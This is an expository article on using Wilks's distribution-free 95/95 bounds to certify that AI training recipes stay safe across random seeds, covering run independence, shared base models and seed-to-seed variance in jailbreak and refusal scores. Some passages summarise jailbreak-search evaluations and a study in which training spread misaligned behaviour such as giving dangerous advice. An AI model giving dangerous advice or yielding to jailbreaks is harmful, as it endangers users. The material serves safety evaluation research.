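Engineers rarely know the true 95% quantile of a reactor simulation's output, because finding it takes too many runs. Mui and Kozlowski (2017) did enough runs to test Wilks's formula in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*. They used TRACE, a code supported by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to simulate an experiment in which water sprays cool a hot mock-up of a fuel assembly. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying 31 inputs, then another 1,000 times with differently shaped input distributions. They treated each set of runs as the whole population and drew 1,000 random subsamples of 59 from it. The subsample's maximum exceeded the population's 95% quantile 949 times in one set and 948 times in the other. Wilks's formula predicts about 952.

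This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but almost any list of 1,000 numbers would have given the same result, because the formula doesn't depend on the distribution. The check can't show that TRACE predicts the temperatures correctly. The simulated peaks averaged about 960 °C, while the experiment's averaged 887 °C. Overestimating the temperature is the safe direction for an error, but no number of simulated runs could have revealed the error without the experiment. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) points out that the 95/95 methods assume the simulated responses are identical to those of a real reactor. A developer who certifies a training recipe makes a similar assumption when using a test score as a proxy for behavior in actual use.

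The bound is usually well above the quantile it has to cover. Hallee and Metzroth measured this for a standard normal distribution, whose 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The table also gives the average content of each bound, from Mendizábal Sanz.

| Runs | Score that serves as the bound | Average bound, in standard deviations | Overshoot | Average content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
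| 59 | largest | 2.313 | 41% | 98.3% |
| 93 | second-largest | 2.115 | 29% | 97.9% |
| 124 | third-largest | 2.034 | 24% | 97.6% |
| 153 | fourth-largest | 1.989 | 21% | 97.4% |
| 181 | fifth-largest | 1.954 | 19% | 97.3% |

The gain shrinks with each order, which is why Hallee and Metzroth stopped at the fourth. For comparison, a method that assumed a normal distribution came within about 3% of the true value, but it used 1,200 runs.

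The percentages look large because they are calculated for a distribution with a mean of zero. If a score is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the true 95th percentile is 116.4 and the maximum of 59 runs averages 123.1, about 6% higher. Only part of the overshoot comes from making no assumption about the distribution's shape. Any bound that has to be high enough in 95% of experiments must be too high in most of them. If the 59 runs were known to come from a normal distribution, the standard 95/95 bound would be the sample mean plus 2.02 sample standard deviations, and more than half of the overshoot would remain.

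Opinions differ on whether a higher order is worth the extra runs. Mui and Kozlowski agree that it brings the bound closer to the true quantile, but they see no benefit for licensing, where they think the most extreme value is what matters. Their view makes sense when the result is far below the limit, but when it is close, a tighter bound can determine whether a sound design passes.

### A second sample gives a different bound

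The most persistent criticism of the method is that its result is not repeatable. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, point out that if an analyst makes 59 runs and a regulator makes 59 more, the regulator's maximum will be higher half the time. They had already called this a "remarkable weakness" at a 2004 meeting, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*. When they repeated their lognormal simulation with 59 draws per sample, the maxima again ranged from 22 to 132.

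Half the time, a second sample of the same size has a higher maximum than the first. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the two samples are interchangeable. The second also has the higher average half the time, and nobody rejects averages for that reason. The one-half probability also applies only before either sample is drawn. In the simulation, the first sample happened to have a high maximum, about 45, and only 234 of the next 1,000 samples exceeded it.

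The sixfold range is a more serious problem, at least for anyone who wants to use the bound as an estimate. But Wilks's theorem guarantees coverage, not that repeating the procedure will give the same bound. For this distribution, large differences in the bound at the upper end make little difference to the share of runs it covers. A bound of 22 covers about 88% of them, 45 covers 99.6%, and 132 covers all but about one in a million.

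Higher-order bounds vary less from one set of runs to the next. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the fourth-largest of 153 runs is about half that of the maximum of 59. The maximum varies much more when the distribution has heavy tails. Hallee and Metzroth found that the choice of order affected repeatability more than anything else they varied.

Pál and Makai prefer to count the runs that stay within the limit. With a limit of 150, the samples with maximums of 22 and 132 would both get a perfect count, so the reported figure would be more stable. With a limit of 45, counting would not help, because about 23% of samples would contain a failure and the rest would not. For a fixed limit, the two tests always give the same result, so the decision to accept or reject is as random as before.

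They also object that the result is not unique. The same 59 runs that give 95% content at 95% confidence also give 98% content at 70% confidence, and infinitely many other pairs of content and confidence. But these statements are all true at once, because they describe different points on one curve. The standard only sets which point everyone reports, and a developer could publish several.

Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, also criticizes the bound for its large bias and scatter, and finds that its relative sampling uncertainty can be 100% or more. He also argues that analysts who simulate a system know more than Wilks's formula uses, because they chose the input distributions themselves, and he proposes picking the inputs systematically instead of at random. This second criticism carries less weight for AI training.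 A developer who tests finished models is sampling the real product, as in the manufacturing problem Wilks set out to solve, and has no comparable knowledge of how a seed will affect the score.

### Fifty-nine clean runs do not exclude failure

Pál and Makai also invented a simple device to show what a clean sample can miss. It has 2,500 possible states, of which 25 (1%) are unsafe. They drew 100 random samples of 59 states each, and 55 of the samples contained no unsafe state. With 90 draws per sample, 45 were clean. With 458 draws, only one was clean, but even then the worst state appeared in just 27 samples.

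In their view, an analyst with a clean sample would falsely conclude that the device is safe. The tolerance bound is still correct in those 55 cases, because the maximum was zero and 99% of the states have a risk of zero, more than the 95% that the bound has to cover. The mistake is to read "at least 95% of states" as "all states".

Fifty-nine clean training runs are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a recipe with that rate produces 59 clean runs 55% of the time.

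### What the two 95s mean

The maximum of 59 runs is a 95/95 bound that covers 98.3% of runs on average, so the next run has a 98.3% chance of falling within it. Multiplying 95% by 95% gives about 90%, which is the lowest average coverage any 95/95 bound could have, not the probability that the next run is safe. A bound would come close to 90% only if it covered exactly 95% of runs in 95% of experiments and almost none in the others.

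Hessling reports a similar figure, expecting up to 10% of standard Wilks bounds to fail instead of 5%. He defines a bound's credibility as the probability that it is conservative relative to the true result. The 10% can't be the chance that a 60th run of the same recipe exceeds all of the first 59, which is 1 in 60 if the runs are independent. A rate that high may be realistic when the true result comes from a different distribution than the sample, as when an imperfect simulation code is used to predict a reactor's behavior.

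The confidence level in 95/95 describes how often the method works across repeated experiments, but others read it as a 95% chance that the recipe is safe. The chance that a particular recipe meets the target also depends on how reliable recipes generally are. Suppose a company tests 1,000 recipes, of which 10 never fail and 990 fail 6% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that 95/95 allows. All 10 good recipes pass a 59-run test. Each of the others has a 2.6% chance of passing (0.94^59), so about 26 of them pass too. Of the 36 recipes that pass, 72% miss the target, even though the test rejected 97% of the bad ones. If half of the 1,000 recipes had been good, only about 2.5% of those that passed would have missed it.

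### Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case

A sample's maximum is the worst score observed, but it can easily be mistaken for an estimate of the worst possible score. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, measured how far apart the two can be. They simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware. Small manufacturing and alignment errors affect 32 properties of each device, and a device meets its specification if all 32 are within tolerance. For each of 120 trained models, they measured the error on 1,000 random devices that met the specification, then used optimization algorithms to search for one that met it with as large an error as possible.

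In all 120 cases, the search found an error 1.06 to 2.71 times as large as the largest among the 1,000 random devices. For four of the models, Roy and colleagues tried 100,000 random devices, and the largest error was still only 47% to 68% of what the search had found.

They also applied the 59-run test to models that predict the average pressure in a heat exchanger. With an error limit of 1%, 11 models passed, and none of their 1,000 random devices exceeded the limit either. For all 11, the search found a device within the tolerances that exceeded it. This is consistent with the Wilks bound, because devices this bad are very rare among random ones. Roy and colleagues recommend using both methods: random testing to estimate how often errors exceed a limit, and search to learn how large they can get.

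Search can't certify safety either, because it gives only a lower bound on the worst error, and a better search might find a larger one. Roy and colleagues also tried to calculate a rigorous upper bound, but over the full range of tolerances it was at least 600 million times as large as the largest error they had found.

An optimization algorithm can search for a bad optical device by making small changes and continuing in whichever direction increases the error. Seeds are harder to search because even adjacent ones, such as 42 and 43, start unrelated sequences of random numbers, so trying many seeds is just more random sampling. This difference matters little for ordinary retraining, where future seeds are drawn the same way as the tested ones. But the bound no longer applies if someone tries thousands of seeds and deliberately releases the worst model.

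Search is more useful inside the evaluation. A developer can run an automated search for jailbreaks on every trained model and use the worst result as that run's score. If the search follows the same procedure each time, Wilks's bound applies to these scores as it does to any others. Reactor engineers already combine the two methods when they search for the worst pipe break and sample the other inputs at random.

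## Are training runs independent draws from one distribution?

Wilks's formula holds only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the future runs the bound is meant to cover. An engineer who samples the inputs of a reactor simulation meets both conditions almost automatically, but a model developer can violate either one without noticing, for example by restarting a run that looks bad or by building every model on the same base model.

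### What makes runs independent

Independence comes mostly from how the developer picks the seeds. If the developer draws each seed at random from a large range and starts every run afresh, the models are independent draws from the recipe's distribution of models, whatever the training program does with the seeds. Choi and colleagues also require that runs share no state and that the developer fix the settings before the first run. Shared state could be a partly trained model saved by an earlier run, or any other random ingredient that the recipe would normally make anew. *Parallel Random Number Generation*, a page in the documentation for the Python library NumPy, explains how to derive many random sequences from one starting number so that they are independent with very high probability. If the developer announces the starting number in advance, outsiders can check that nobody replaced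 an unlucky seed.

Independence matters more than identical distributions. If n runs are independent but have different failure probabilities that average p, the chance that all of them pass is at most (1 − p)^n, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. If a developer makes 30 runs on one type of processor and 29 on another and none fails, the usual 5% limit still holds for the failure rate averaged over the two types in those proportions. It doesn't hold for each type separately, since 29 clean runs on the second type only rule out failure rates above about 10%.

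### Discarded runs and tuned settings

The sample has to include every run, even those the developer discarded. Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards (the documents that accompany published models) of 300 fine-tuned language models. Two cards describe the released model as the best of three seeds, and another mentions a collapsed run that its publisher discarded. Such selection can hide a high failure rate. If a recipe fails 20% of the time, the best of three runs passes 99.2% of the time. A sample of 59 models selected this way would have no failures 62% of the time, while 59 unselected runs would all pass about twice in a million attempts.

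A developer can select among trained models if the selection is part of the recipe. The recipe can be "train three models and keep the best", for example, as long as every later model is produced the same way. One run of that recipe then takes three trainings. The selection must not use the evaluation that produces the score, because the chosen model would then look safer than it is. The same applies to early stopping. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of safety fine-tuning, found that longer training can reduce refusals of harmless requests while increasing compliance with harmful ones, and it favors choosing the stopping point from the measured trade-off. This is a sensible way to build a model, but certifying the recipe requires separate prompts for choosing the stopping point and for scoring the model.

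The developer also needs a rule for interrupted runs. If a disk fails, the developer can repeat the run, because the fault has nothing to do with the model. Abandoning a run because its training curve looks bad is selection, unless the developer will do the same with every later model.

Tuning creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 learning rates with one run each, picks the best and counts that run as the first of the 59. That run won partly because luck lowered its score. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes a less obvious version, in which someone who keeps changing a model and retraining it is also searching for a lucky seed, even if the changes have no effect. The remedy is to freeze the settings and start counting again with fresh seeds. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which is about certifying that a model update makes nothing worse, used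 five seeds for development and reserved another five for a single final replication.

If a developer tunes the training settings on the evaluation and then makes 59 new runs with fresh seeds, the runs are still independent draws from the tuned recipe, so Wilks's bound is valid for their scores on those prompts. But if the settings are overfitted to those prompts, scores may be worse on others, and testing the 59 runs on the same prompts won't reveal this.

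### New hardware, software or data

A later change to the recipe can move the distribution of scores. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions, even with settings that make training repeatable on each type. Runs with different seeds also make different predictions, so this alone doesn't invalidate a bound. The bound fails only if the new hardware makes high scores more common.

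The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues gives some idea of which changes matter. Moving pretraining to different processors and software had no detectable effect on how closely two models agreed about which jailbreaks work. For fine-tuning, Chang and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the training data structures among eight processors. This choice should mainly affect speed, but one option raised the training loss by an average of 0.37 in a 50-step test, and they rejected it. The option they adopted made fine-tuning about three times as fast and left the models' responses nearly unchanged.

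Changing the data had a much larger effect. Chang and colleagues took three base models and replaced the safety examples in their fine-tuning data with the same number from other public sources. The average jailbreak success rate, according to their automatic judge, fell from 49% to 25%. A bound from the old data would have been just as useless if the rate had risen. Even a small difference late in pretraining can matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two branches of one pretraining run ended with 500 million tokens (word fragments) of different text, general web text for one and a safety-related mix for the other. After identical post-training, the two models refused harmful requests at different rates. Choi and colleagues, who count any change of data as a new recipe, also saw failure rates rise sharply when they moved a recipe to new tasks.

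### Many models on one base run

The most serious threat to independence is a shared base model. Developers usually pretrain a language model once, at great expense, and then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training takes far less computing, so developers may be tempted to repeat only that stage 59 times.

Suppose one base run in ten has a flaw that makes every model built on it fail, and models built on the other bases always pass. If a developer pretrains one base and post-trains it 59 times, all 59 models pass with probability 0.9. If the developer instead makes 59 independent full runs, each with its own base, all of them pass with probability 0.9^59, or about 0.002. So 59 passes are strong evidence against a flaw this common only if the models come from independent bases.

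Sharing a base run can make a bad recipe more likely to produce a clean sample, but never less likely. Let p_B be the failure probability of models built on base run B, and let p be the average of p_B over all possible bases. For n post-training runs on one base, the chance of a clean sample is the average of (1 − p_B)^n over all possible bases. For n full runs, it is (1 − p)^n. The first is never smaller than the second, and they are equal only if n is 1 or all bases have the same failure probability.

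The 59 runs do support a 95/95 claim about future models built on the same base model. That may be enough for a service that fine-tunes one fixed base model for all its customers. If the recipe is defined to include the base model, the claim covers the whole recipe. It no longer applies once the developer replaces the base model, even with one from a new pretraining run on the same data.

The same problem arises in medical data with several measurements per patient. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish predicting another measurement on a patient already in the data from predicting one on a new patient. For a new patient, the ranking argument behind prediction bounds fails if any patient contributes more than one measurement, because measurements on the same patient resemble each other more than they resemble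 the new one. Base runs correspond to patients here.

Checks of seed stability in safety research can have this problem too. *Safety for Whom?* compared seeds 42 and 123 for three fine-tuning recipes, all starting from the same base model, Qwen3-8B. The two seeds differed by up to 8 percentage points in refusals on one set of harmless prompts, and by up to 2.3 points in unsafe responses. Two runs support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 22% of future runs from this base model would be no worse than the worse of the two.

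### How much depends on the base run

The one-in-ten flaw is hypothetical. To measure how much base runs differ in safety, Chang and colleagues took 75 base models, each with one billion parameters, from a public collection. The models came from three pretraining runs, with different seeds, on each of 25 text datasets. The researchers applied the same safety training to each base model with two different seeds, producing 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge labeled each response as a refusal or not.

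They first asked whether different models fail to refuse the same prompts. For every pair of models, they correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts and corrected the result for the noise of having only 20 responses.

| What the two models share | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The base run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The pretraining data, but not the base run | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
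| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Two models from one base run have nearly the same weaknesses. The correlation between two models' weaknesses is 0.173 lower when they come from different base runs, and only another 0.032 lower when they also have different data. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets. Human labels on a sample of responses from four models also showed more agreement between models from the same base run than between models from different base runs.

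This affects any score based on particular attacks. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model also worked best on another model from the same base run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different base runs on the same data. A developer who finds the strongest attack on one base and uses it to score all later runs may be testing models from other bases with a relatively weak attack.

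Certification more often concerns the average rate at which jailbreaks succeed, and there the data matter more. The shares of its variance given earlier, which include a correction for the judge's errors, come with these intervals:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

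The intervals are wide because they rest on only 25 datasets. A training recipe fixes the data, so only the base run and the post-training seed can vary within it. They contributed standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points on the judge's scale. Chang and colleagues don't claim that the base run contributes more, since the interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero. Either way, repeating only the post-training leaves out a large part of the variation.

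These figures give a rough estimate of how much a shared base weakens Wilks's bound. If both sources of variation follow normal distributions with those standard deviations, the worst of 59 post-training runs on one base covers 95% of all models from the full recipe with only about 40% confidence, compared with 95% for 59 independent full runs. Ten independent full runs would also give about 40%.

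The base run mattered even more for the rate at which models refused harmless prompts, accounting for 72% of the variance, against 16% for the post-training seed and 12% for the data. A developer who certifies a recipe against excessive refusals would therefore have more reason to repeat the pretraining than one who tests only for jailbreaks.

The study was limited to models with at most one billion parameters, because larger pretraining runs cost much more. It used only one family of pretraining runs and one published post-training procedure, without that procedure's reinforcement learning stages. The correlation gap between shared and separate base runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, which is too little evidence to predict the gap at the size of commercial models. Three base runs per dataset can show how much base models usually differ,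 but not how often one is disastrously bad.

### The same seed, but a different run

Reusing a base run's seed was not enough to reproduce the run in the experiment described earlier. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run from its original seed, the repeats started from identical initial weights but recovered less than a fifth of the similarity that comes from sharing the run.

A separate test compared runs with the same seed step by step. After the first training step, nearly all of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference had grown to about 2%. After the full run of 69,369 steps, the distance between the original model's weights and the repeated model's was 94% of the distance between the original and a model trained with a different seed.

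One run shared only the initial weights with the original, and another shared only the order of the data. Sharing either one had no detectable effect on the correlation, which was 0.822 for models that shared one and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

Post-training is much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 models a second time from the same base and seed, changing only how the processors divided the work. The two versions of each model matched about as closely as repeated tests of one model do, and their average jailbreak rates differed by less than one percentage point.

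This matters because many people never change the seed. In Choi and colleagues' random sample, 92 of the 110 model cards that list a seed give 42, the default of a popular training library. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that 24 relied on a single fixed seed. If a developer post-trains one base 59 times with seed 42, the results are near copies of one model and count as little more than a single run. If a developer pretrains 59 bases with seed 42, they will differ almost as much as bases with different seeds, but they will be slightly more alike, so they aren't quite a random sample of what the recipe can produce. Image classifiers can fall in between. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the standard deviation in accuracy across 50 runs with one seed was 74% of that across 50 runs with different seeds.

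Runs with one fixed seed are best treated as draws from a narrower recipe that includes the seed. A developer can use them to certify that recipe, just as runs on one base model can be used to certify that base. A developer who certified a recipe with random seeds should also pick the released model's seed at random. If the released model reuses the seed from development, the settings may be fitted to that seed, which could make the model better or worse than a run with a random seed.

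### What nested designs can certify

A developer who can afford a few base runs and many post-training runs has to decide how to combine them. In a nested design, each base gets several post-training runs. The following table compares ways of making 60 models, and its middle columns give the chance that all 60 pass under each of two flawed recipes. In the first recipe, one base in ten produces only failing models, so 10% of models fail overall. In the second, one base in ten produces failing models half the time, so 5% fail overall.

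| Base runs | Post-training runs on each | All 60 pass: bad bases always fail | All 60 pass: bad bases fail half the time | Guaranteed content at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
| 30 | 2 | 4% | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 3 | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 10 | 6 | 35% | 35% | 74% |
| 3 | 20 | 73% | 73% | 37% |
| 1 | 60 | 90% | 90% | 5% |

The last column refers to models from the full recipe, each with a new base. It equals 0.05^(1/k), where k is the number of bases, and depends on nothing else. This is because, without an assumption about how models from one base vary, a developer can't rule out a recipe like the first one, where a second model from the same base adds no information. One of Dunn and colleagues' methods uses the same idea and keeps one random observation from each group. The remaining observations are independent, so the usual theory applies, with the number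 of groups as the sample size. A two-sided 95% prediction interval then requires at least 39 groups, however many observations each group has.

Extra post-training runs are still useful. With 20 bases, the second recipe would pass 36% of the time if one model from each were tested, and 16% of the time if three were. Extra runs also support a stronger claim about each base. Suppose ten bases have six models each, and each base's score is that of its worst model. The ten scores are independent, so with 95% confidence the highest is at least as high as the worst score among six models for at least 74% of new bases. Testing one model per base would give the same 74%, but only for one model from each new base.

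Doing many runs on each base model makes sense when the bases are few and fixed. A company that offers three base models for fine-tuning can do 59 runs on each and certify each base separately. Each certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 14%. If the company only wants to limit the average failure rate over the three bases, about 20 runs on each are enough, by the same argument as for the two types of processor. In either case, the runs provide little evidence about a fourth base.

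An older nested collection has more base runs from a single recipe, though none of its models had safety training. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 pretraining runs of the language model BERT so that researchers could distinguish properties of one trained model from properties of the training procedure. They fine-tuned each base five times per task. The resulting 125 models per task include only 25 independent draws from the full procedure, which would guarantee a content of only 89%. The published scores are also unsuitable for this purpose, because Sellam and colleagues picked the best learning rate on the same data they report and then averaged the five results. Their statistical method resamples both the pretraining seeds and the test examples, but it estimates average performance, not how often a run fails.

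Adding bases also helps more than adding post-training runs when the aim is only to estimate the average. Chang and colleagues calculated the standard error of the measured jailbreak rate, which is how far it would typically lie from the true average for a dataset. With one base and four post-training runs, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. With two bases and one run on each, it is 2.4, from half as many models, and with three bases and one run on each, it is 2.0. To reach one point, a developer would need at least eight bases, no matter how often each is post-trained.

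## How do safety scores vary from seed to seed?

Wilks's bound holds for any distribution of scores, but the shape of the distribution determines how bad the runs above the bound can be and whether a developer with only a few runs gets any warning of them.

### Four possible shapes

Suppose five runs of a recipe have error rates between 2.8% and 3.3%. Several quite different distributions could easily produce that sample.

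The recipe may have a narrow spread, meaning that nearly all its runs have scores that are close together compared with their distance from the limit. The five runs then represent the recipe fairly well. A sixth may be worse than any of them, but not by much.

The runs may instead fall into separate groups, with most scoring near 3%, the failed runs near 40%, and few in between. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture and, because it has two peaks, bimodal. If five runs all come from the group near 3%, their scores look the same as scores from a narrow distribution. Once one run fails, its score shows roughly what other failed runs will score.

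Rare outliers are runs whose scores are far from the rest, sometimes with an identifiable cause, such as a moment when training became unstable. They may belong to a group of failed runs that is too small to recognize as a group.

With a heavy tail, scores become rarer as they get worse, with no separate group of bad runs. They become rarer so slowly that the worst score varies widely from one sample to the next. If the worst score so far is 10%, the next one to exceed it might be 12% or 60%. An error rate can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it can't exceed 100%, but its distribution can look heavy-tailed over most of its range. A score with no upper limit, such as the total penalty for a robot's collisions, can have a true heavy tail.

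A developer who knows that failed runs have similar scores mainly has to learn how often they occur. If the scores have a heavy tail, the developer also has to worry about how bad the next failure will be, which is hard to predict from the failures so far.

### Three safety measurements

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They ran each combination five times, changing only the seed, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data. The test, SORRY-Bench, has 440 requests that a model should refuse. The score is the share that the model fulfills, according to an automatic judge.

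Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the five models' scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some of that range probably comes from randomness in the tests. The models appear to have chosen their words partly at random, so even a single model would get a different score each time. If every request had an independent 78% chance of success, the scores from five tests of one model would typically span four to five percentage points. Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes this spread smaller. Most of the nine points therefore seem to come from training, although Fraser and colleagues singled out this case because it had the widest range.

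In other experiments, the seed determined whether a failure happened at all. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to stop bad behavior learned in one context from spreading to others. They gave a 120-billion-parameter model extra training on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, which they named with an invented word. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving dangerous advice while telling it that it was in that mode, and tested it without mentioning the mode.

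With one set of documents, which covered three types of misbehavior, every run stayed near zero misalignment outside the mode. Misalignment spread in at least one run with each of the other document sets, and with a simpler method that uses no special documents and only tells the model during training that it gives dangerous advice.

The runs also differed in when misalignment began to climb. It could start several hundred steps earlier with one seed than with another, and with some seeds it never rose much in the 2,000 steps of training. O'Brien and colleagues warn that no single run follows the average curve.

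This timing suggests one way separate groups can arise. If every run eventually goes through the same rapid change, stopping them all at step 2,000 leaves some before the change and some after it. The good group would then shrink with longer training. A developer who certified the recipe at 2,000 steps could not assume that the result held at 3,000.

The samples were small. Most models had three seeds in a second experiment, which also rewarded them for following formatting instructions. A recipe that fails 30% of the time produces three clean runs in a row 34% of the time. The runs with the best document set were all clean, but they shared a single copy of the model that had received the extra training. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated that training on a fresh, equally large sample of documents, the protection was much weaker. They concluded that whether the extra training works is partly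 a matter of chance.

The figures for the second experiment also omit two runs of the simpler method. One was only half evaluated, and in the other the model's ability to follow instructions had collapsed. A replacement run has since been added, but an estimate of how often the method goes wrong would still have to count the collapsed run.

Models that score almost the same on an ordinary test can score very differently on a safety test. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small classifiers on images of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For 100 test images per model, they used a program to try to prove that changing each pixel's value by up to 0.007 could not alter the model's answer. On average, 45.7% of a model's images had no such proof, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across models.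 The best and worst models were 83 points apart. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy was 0.057 points.

The contrast with accuracy arises partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. The program had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful change exists. Still, the differences between models are real. When Le and Cao split the set of images in two, the models' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.986.

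How large the spread looks depends on the tolerance, which is the size of the change that the proof must rule out. The average share of images without a proof rose from 18.4% at a tolerance of 0.006 to 77.7% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. The typical difference between seeds, 28.9 points, is therefore equivalent to changing the tolerance by about a seventh. That seems much smaller, but a developer with a fixed requirement of 0.007 would still get a good model from one seed and a bad one from another.

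On a second task, recognizing frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the tolerance. The correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31 on this task, so part of the spread may come from the choice of test images.

The digit scores seem to be spread over a broad range rather than clustered in two tight groups. Two tight groups 83 points apart, with the observed average, would have a standard deviation above 40. Ten scores evenly spaced over the same range would have one of about 28, which is close to the actual figure. So scores can vary this much between seeds without either a failed group or a heavy tail.

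### Larger samples of other scores

Researchers have repeated training more often for scores that have little to do with safety. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 50 pretraining runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy on general knowledge and language tests was mostly stable. On four tests, they looked for outliers, meaning runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found two, both at 410 million parameters, and only those two runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

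This is good evidence that pretraining usually gives a narrow spread on such tests, but the outlier rule detects isolated failures better than groups of them. If three of ten runs fail equally badly, they raise the average and the standard deviation so much that each lies only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and the rule flags none of them. If scores were normally distributed, the rule would also flag about five of the 200 combinations of run and test by chance, so the loss spikes are better evidence than the scores that something went wrong in those two runs.

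It's also unclear whether larger models fail this way more often. If outliers were equally likely at every model size, two of them would have the same model size 18% of the time.

Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, which is closer to a safety score, and found much more variation between seeds. They attributed this to unreliable tests with few or poor questions, not to real differences between the models.

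The clearest evidence for separate groups comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

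They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with 500 million parameters. They made 80 copies, reset parts of each copy's final layers to random values, and trained each one further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they didn't give answers in a valid form, and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Most copies failed when questions made up 5% of the data, and none failed above 20%. A model three times as large had no group of failed copies even at 10%.

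Pass/fail scoring can create groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the test questions, which varies continuously with the probability a model gives to the right answer. The seeds still fell into two groups on this measure, and Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample is from the closest distribution with one peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). But the training loss had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so a developer who looked only at its distribution would not have seen the two groups.

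In a third experiment, on English grammar, three-layer models all scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Either set of scores could average 70%.

These tests measure ability, and nobody has shown that refusals or harmful compliance follow the same pattern. If they do, results from small models could overstate or understate the risk of failure in larger ones. A recipe may produce no failed group at one size and a substantial one at the next, and the group may disappear again as the models grow or the data change.

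Safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns reward for a task and incurs a cost for unsafe events, offers a sample between these extremes. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. Across tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the average score fell from about 90% of that average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. They concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks.

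That conclusion applies to averages, and even for averages it follows largely from the standard formula. For normally distributed scores, the formula alone would reduce a half-width of 40% at three seeds to about 21% at five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so they gave a narrower interval than all 20 did. On the hardest tasks, the half-width stayed at about 30% when the number of seeds rose from ten to 20, although doubling the runs should normally cut it by nearly a third. Further failures in the later runs would explain this, and Tomilin and colleagues report that the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy.

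Their figures combine reward and cost, so they don't show how safety alone varies. For example, an agent that learns nothing might earn no reward but cause little harm.

### What a few seeds can show

For each sample size, the third column of the next table gives the confidence that the range from the best to the worst score covers 95% of all runs. The last two columns give the probability that the sample contains no run from a failed group.

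| Seeds | Used by | Confidence that the range covers 95% of runs | Chance of missing a group with 10% of runs | Chance of missing a group with 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | O'Brien and colleagues, for most models in the second experiment | 0.7% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | Fraser and colleagues | 2% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | Le and Cao; van der Wal and colleagues, for each size | 9% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | Tomilin and colleagues | 26% | 12% | 82% |
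| 80 | Zhao and colleagues, for Qwen and grammar | 91% | 0.02% | 45% |
| 200 | Zhao and colleagues, for addition | over 99.9% | almost 0% | 13% |

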